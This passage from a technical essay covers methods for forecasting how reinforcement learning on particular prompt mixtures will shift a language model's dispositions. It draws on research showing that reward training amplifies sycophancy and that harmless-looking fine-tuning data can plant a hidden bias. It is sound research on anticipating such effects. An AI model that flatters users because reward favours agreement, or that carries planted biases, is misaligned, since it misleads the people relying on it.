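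Removing prompts can also fail to reveal a real cause. If code prompts and mathematics prompts would each be enough to teach a model to check its work, removing only one kind changes nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Adding up the scores of individual examples can't detect this, because a group's influence is not generally the sum of its members' influences. It also helps to restart from the same checkpoint and train on the suspected prompts alone. If the habit grows in that run but also survives when those prompts are removed, the model had more than one way to learn it.

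## Forecasting dispositions before training

Developers can trace a disposition to its training prompts only after it has appeared, when they have already paid for the run. A forecast made before training would help them choose between prompt sets. It would also be a harder test of a causal explanation, since anyone can adjust an explanation to fit a result they have already seen.

A forecast should be specific enough that the results could show it to be wrong. For example, a forecaster might predict that 400 steps of GRPO on a given mixture of 30% hard and 70% easy problems will raise self-checking on 500 new geometry problems from 30% of answers to 38%. The forecaster might also give an 80% chance that the final rate will be between 33% and 43%. This forecast specifies the prompts, the rest of the recipe, the disposition and its test, the size of the change and the uncertainty. Leaving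 any of these out makes a wrong forecast easier to defend. If the test isn't named, the forecaster could try several measures of checking and report the one that rose. Without an interval, a final rate of 34% could count as either a success or a failure.

### A baseline from the starting model's answers

A simple formula gives more elaborate methods something to beat. Suppose training makes the starting model's answers to a prompt more or less likely according to their reward and changes nothing else. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward, the trained model's probability is

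$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of training. This is an exponential tilt, the exact solution when a trainer maximizes reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if the answer shows a behavior and 0 otherwise. For small $\lambda$, $e^{\lambda r}$ is about $1 + \lambda r$, so the behavior's new rate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[b\,e^{\lambda r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]} \approx \mathbb{E}[b] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[br]-\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big).$$

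The expression in brackets is the covariance of behavior and reward among the starting model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result and an exact version of it. The paper covers rewards learned from human preferences, so applying the formula to reasoning RL, as in the next example, is an illustration and not an established method.

Suppose the starting model checks its work in 30% of its answers to a prompt, and is right 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. The covariance is the behavior's rate, times the rate of its absence, times the difference in accuracy:

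$$0.3 \times 0.7 \times (0.6-0.4) = 0.042.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the formula predicts that checking will rise from 30% to 34.2%. The exact tilt gives 34.0%.

The forecaster doesn't know $\lambda$ before training, but can state the forecast in terms of accuracy instead. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the tilt changes only the proportion of right answers. In the example, 39.1% of right answers and 22.2% of wrong ones contain a check, so each 10-point gain in accuracy on the prompt adds 1.7 points to the share of answers with a check. The tilt can't raise that share above 39.1%, even if every answer becomes right. If the share reached 60%, training must have done more than favor the starting model's right answers. For some of its robot tasks, *CriticHack* (2026) likewise sets the strength of the tilt from the gain in reward that training reached. Before the run,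 a forecaster would have to predict that gain separately.

The baseline can also distinguish between prompt mixtures, as these invented figures for two kinds of problem show.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a check | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy with a check | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy without one | 85% | 20% |
| Covariance | 0.0045 | 0.025 |

Each hard problem should increase checking more than five times as much as each easy one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would reduce that ratio to about 4.5. The forecaster has to calculate the covariance for each prompt and then average the results. If we pool the answers to equal numbers of easy and hard problems, those with a check are right 40% of the time and those without one 62%, because the model checks mostly when a problem is hard. We would then forecast that checking will decline,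 although it helps on both kinds of problem.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the covariance predicts the direction of change in sycophancy. They took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer and had reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The test selected among a fixed model's answers, as the tilt describes, so it doesn't show that a training run would follow the same path.

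### Where the baseline fails

The formula predicts how a behavior will change on the training prompts, but a disposition is a tendency on other prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes unexpected transfer from training tasks with a simulated user. Some of these tasks required the model to ask for missing information, and the model then began to ask unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations. The covariance on the training tasks could have predicted more questions on those tasks, but not their spread to other conversations. Transfer can also be selective. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can route different problems to different strategies from pretraining, in which case the average rate of a behavior may hide a rise on some prompts and a fall on others.

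The forecast also fails when a behavior is absent at the start. If a model never abstains, the covariance of abstention and reward is zero, and so is the predicted change under any reward. Reflection's model rarely abstained, so the company first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which were abstentions. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. A forecast for the original model would not have applied to the model that entered reinforcement learning.

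Very rare behaviors are harder still to forecast, because chance decides whether the model is rewarded for them early on. In an artificial game, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that the outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. When that number was near a critical threshold, chance decided the outcome. A forecast in such a case should have two peaks, for example a 40% chance that the behavior never takes hold and a 60% chance that it becomes common, because the average describes neither outcome. Estimating a low starting rate also takes many samples, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues for measuring the wider distribution of a model's answers as well as its first attempts.

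Third, the baseline predicts that random rewards won't change code use, but code use rose when Shao and colleagues trained with them. The baseline includes only the algorithm's overall strength, so it can't capture effects such as clipping.

With graded rewards, even the predicted direction of a change can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues show that a few extremely high-scoring answers can reverse a change under strong training, because the exponential gives them so much weight. This can't happen to the tilt on a single prompt when answers are scored only as right or wrong, since all right answers then have the same weight.

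### Forecasts from data that already contain answers

Most forecasting methods were built for training data that include the answers a model should learn from. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a four-step method to try to predict how a model will change when fine-tuned on text that looks harmless but carries a hidden bias.

1. Run the untrained model on each training example and record its internal activations at the last token, in every layer.
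2. Average these activations over the dataset, layer by layer.
3. Add a multiple $\alpha$ of the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?"
4. Use the rate of biased answers as the forecast.

On Qwen3-14B, this took about 450 seconds of computing time per dataset, while fine-tuning took 1,708 seconds on one dataset and 2,519 on another. The table shows the percentage of answers that named each favorite.

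| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were good. The third had the right direction but missed almost all of the change, and the fourth had the wrong direction. On average the forecasts missed by 40.5 points, while predicting no change would have missed by 46. In four further tests of how often the model gave unsafe responses, the method's average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

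Even this small advantage may be overstated. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, which a forecaster couldn't do without knowing the outcome. They could fix this by choosing $\alpha$ on some datasets and testing it on others. The New York City case also shows why forecasts need a control. Training on ordinary data lowered that preference too, to 0.8%, so most of the fall probably had nothing to do with the hidden bias.

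In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire got a much stronger result for preference data, which pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in the preferred answers and grouped related features into clusters. The prediction is that clusters favoring the preferred answers will become more active after training. This method is close to the covariance baseline, but it compares preferred and rejected answers instead of right and wrong ones.

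They then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 such pairs, and compared the model's answers before and after. The predicted and actual changes had an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. But the test prompts also came from Dolci, so this result doesn't show whether the predictions hold for new kinds of prompt. It also covers many clusters but only one model and one dataset. Trying a second dataset would be a more demanding test than adding clusters.

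In a second analysis, closer to the question of which prompts teach what, Bhalla and colleagues predicted how answers would change on particular kinds of prompt, and $R^2$ fell to 0.58. They suggest that many of these kinds were too rare to have a noticeable effect, often making up about 0.1% of the data. Some of the local changes still mattered. Goodfire's blog post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that sycophancy was roughly unchanged overall but increased in replies to nonsensical questions about physics.

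Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its product for developers, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The post describes the method as predicting what "RL" will amplify, but the experiments used DPO on fixed answers. The post lists reasoning RL among the training stages the company wants to cover in future.

### Prompts without answers

In reasoning RL the model writes the answers itself, so an average of the prompts' activations would not capture which answers training rewards. If two teams trained on the same prompts, one rewarding right answers and the other wrong ones, the method in *From Data to Behavior* would give both the same forecast.

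The forecaster has to simulate what the model will try. A reasonable first step is to sample answers from the starting model and grade them. Sampling 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would produce about 0.5% as many answers as a 400-step training run with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. That is enough to estimate a covariance of 0.042 to within about 0.002. Right and wrong answers could also replace the preferred and rejected ones in Goodfire's method. However, the sample describes only the first update, because a changed model writes the answers after that.

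Reflection's report offers an equation for what happens next. Let $p$ be a behavior's current rate and $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Let $g$ be the behavior's advantage, the average reward of answers that show it minus that of answers that don't, in units of the standard deviation within a group. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $k$ is a learning constant for the recipe. Reflection fitted $k$ on one completed run and reused it for others. It measured $p$ and $g$ before training from a few dozen groups of graded answers.

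The equation and the tilt give different long-run forecasts. In the earlier example, checking has an advantage of 0.4 standard deviations. If that advantage stays fixed, Reflection's equation takes checking towards 100%, while the tilt stops at 39.1%. The tilt doesn't account for a model learning to check in general, beyond favoring particular right answers. Checking may also become less useful as the model gets better at solving problems without it, which the equation ignores if the advantage is held fixed. Measuring $g$ again partway through a short pilot run would show how quickly it changes.

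Their predictions also differ for rare behaviors. With the same advantage, a behavior at 1% would grow about 21 times more slowly than one at 30% under the covariance baseline, and about 450 times more slowly under Reflection's equation. An experimenter could test this by changing the starting rate while keeping the prompts fixed. Clay and colleagues used this kind of design, fine-tuning models towards or away from a target behavior before reinforcement learning.

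Reflection tested a related equation for reward on 318 training runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best of several attempts by the starting model. That is impressive for an equation with one constant fitted on one run. But reward is not a disposition, and correlation ignores scale, so forecasts that were always half the true gain could have a correlation of 1. Reflection also claims that the equation predicted whether behaviors such as unnecessary formatting would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The runs targeted conversational and alignment goals, often with language models as judges. The evidence comes from the developer itself and provides little information about the effect of changing the prompts in reasoning RL.

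A developer can also combine models it has already trained. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) starts from several models trained from the same original on different rewards. To predict the effect of a new reward, it takes a weighted sum of the changes that each earlier reward made to the log-probability of the next token, with the weights fitted on a small set of graded answers. In one experiment, models trained separately for correct answers and for response length were enough to predict both the accuracy and the length produced by mixed rewards. The method also gives a coverage score in advance, which is low when the existing models can't represent the new reward well.

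Hamidieh and colleagues varied the reward rather than the training prompts. An experimenter might use a similar method for prompts by training one model on algebra, one on geometry and one on code, then combining the models to predict the effect of training on a mixture. This would fail if the subjects interact, for example if practice on code changes how a model approaches algebra. The experimenter would have to train models on some real mixtures to find out.

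If no forecast from the starting model is good enough, the developer can begin the run and watch. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected error of a fine-tuning forecast into two parts:

$$\text{error}(c) \approx E_{\text{fixed}} + K c^{-a}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of training steps observed so far, and $E_{\text{fixed}}$ is the error that would remain even after observing the whole run. The second part shrinks as the forecaster observes more training, and $a$ sets how fast. Halving it takes twice as many observed steps at $a = 1$ and 16 times as many at $a = 0.25$.

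Luo and colleagues did 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each task and observation length. They found that a few steps were enough to forecast performance on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, while grade-school mathematics needed much longer observation. A disposition that starts rare and spreads suddenly may also be hard to predict from a short observation. Longer observation takes more compute, so the forecaster should stop when the expected improvement in the forecast no longer justifies another step.

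A language model could also learn to forecast how training would change it. An experimenter would train copies of the model on many small datasets and record how each copy answered unrelated questions. Another copy, the forecaster, would see a sample of one dataset in its prompt and learn to give the answers that the copy trained on that dataset had given. The experimenter would then test the forecaster on datasets that were not in its own training. In reasoning RL, each dataset would need its own training run, so the method would take a lot of compute unless the forecaster could learn from small models and still be right about large ones. The experimenter would also have to include surprising results, because a forecaster trained only on obvious ones could succeed by assuming that training on a habit produces more of it.

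### A trial with held-out mixtures

A fair comparison of these methods needs results that no forecaster has seen. An experimenter could prepare 24 mixtures of training prompts that vary in difficulty, subject and the share of unanswerable problems, and plan four training runs of a small model on each. Forecasters would get the results for 16 mixtures. For the other eight, they would get the prompts, the training recipe and the starting model, which they could sample from but not train.

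Some held-out mixtures should lie between the open ones, and some should lie outside their range. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a single fit to thirteen recipes predicted the outcome of a left-out recipe that lay between the others, but not of one that lay beyond them. A dose curve fitted to the open mixtures might likewise predict well at 20% unanswerable problems and badly at 60%.

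The forecasters would publish their forecasts, the test prompts and the scoring code before the held-out runs began. Each forecast would be a probability distribution for the final rate of a disposition. The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, one proper score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who believes that checking has a 70% chance of rising expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

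For a rate, the continuous ranked probability score extends the same idea. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the rate will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the observed rate, the penalty is

$$\int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For a forecast with no spread, the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result. The table gives penalties in percentage points for three bell-shaped forecasts of a habit that starts at 30%.

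| Forecast | Penalty if the result is 41% | Penalty if the result is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, standard deviation 1 point | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 40%, standard deviation 5 points | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| No change (30%), standard deviation 5 points | 8.2 | 17.2 |

The confident forecast does better when it is nearly right and worse when it is wrong. The "no change" forecast also needs a realistic spread, because otherwise another forecast could beat it just by having a wider spread. Even perfect knowledge of the recipe's average result would not bring the penalty to zero. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected penalty can't fall below about 2.8 for one run, or about 1.4 for the average of four runs.

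A forecasting method should at least beat a prediction of no change, which will be hard for dispositions that barely move. The covariance baseline would use graded answers from the starting model and a single strength fitted on the open mixtures. For the language model's guess, the experimenter would give a general-purpose model the training recipe, sample prompts and the disposition's starting rate, then ask for a probability distribution over the rate after training. If an elaborate method only matched that guess, its access to the starting model's internals would not have improved the forecast.

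The trial also needs a fourth comparison, a forecast of the same change for every mixture. Suppose all 24 mixtures raise checking by about 10 points. A forecaster who always predicts 10 would easily beat "no change" without knowing anything about the prompts. Only a method that beats the constant forecast has predicted how the choice of prompts affects the habit.

The comparison should treat each mixture as one result, however many dispositions the experimenter measures. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on all eight held-out mixtures about 0.8% of the time. Six wins out of eight would be much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time.

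### What success on a new starting model would add

A forecaster could do well in this trial without understanding why any habit spreads. With 16 mixtures and one starting model, a regression might estimate how much hard problems increase checking, then interpolate to predict the results of other mixtures. That would help a developer who planned to train the same model again, but it would not show whether the relationship depended on that model's existing habits.

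To test this, the experimenter would freeze every fitted constant and repeat the forecasts for a model from another family. The forecaster could sample and grade the new model's answers but would see none of its training results. If the forecasts still beat the constant forecast, a behavior's starting rate and its advantage on each kind of prompt would probably explain much of why the same prompts affect models differently. The fit in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* failed on new model sizes, so forecasts that succeed for one model may fail for another. Forecasts for a much larger model would also need results at several smaller sizes to show whether the error grows with scale.

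The new models should include some with unusual habits, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's frequent use of code, and some in which the target behavior is almost absent. Developers usually have to choose prompts for a model that nobody has yet trained with reasoning RL. A method that worked on both kinds of model would help them do this in a way that a fitted curve does not.
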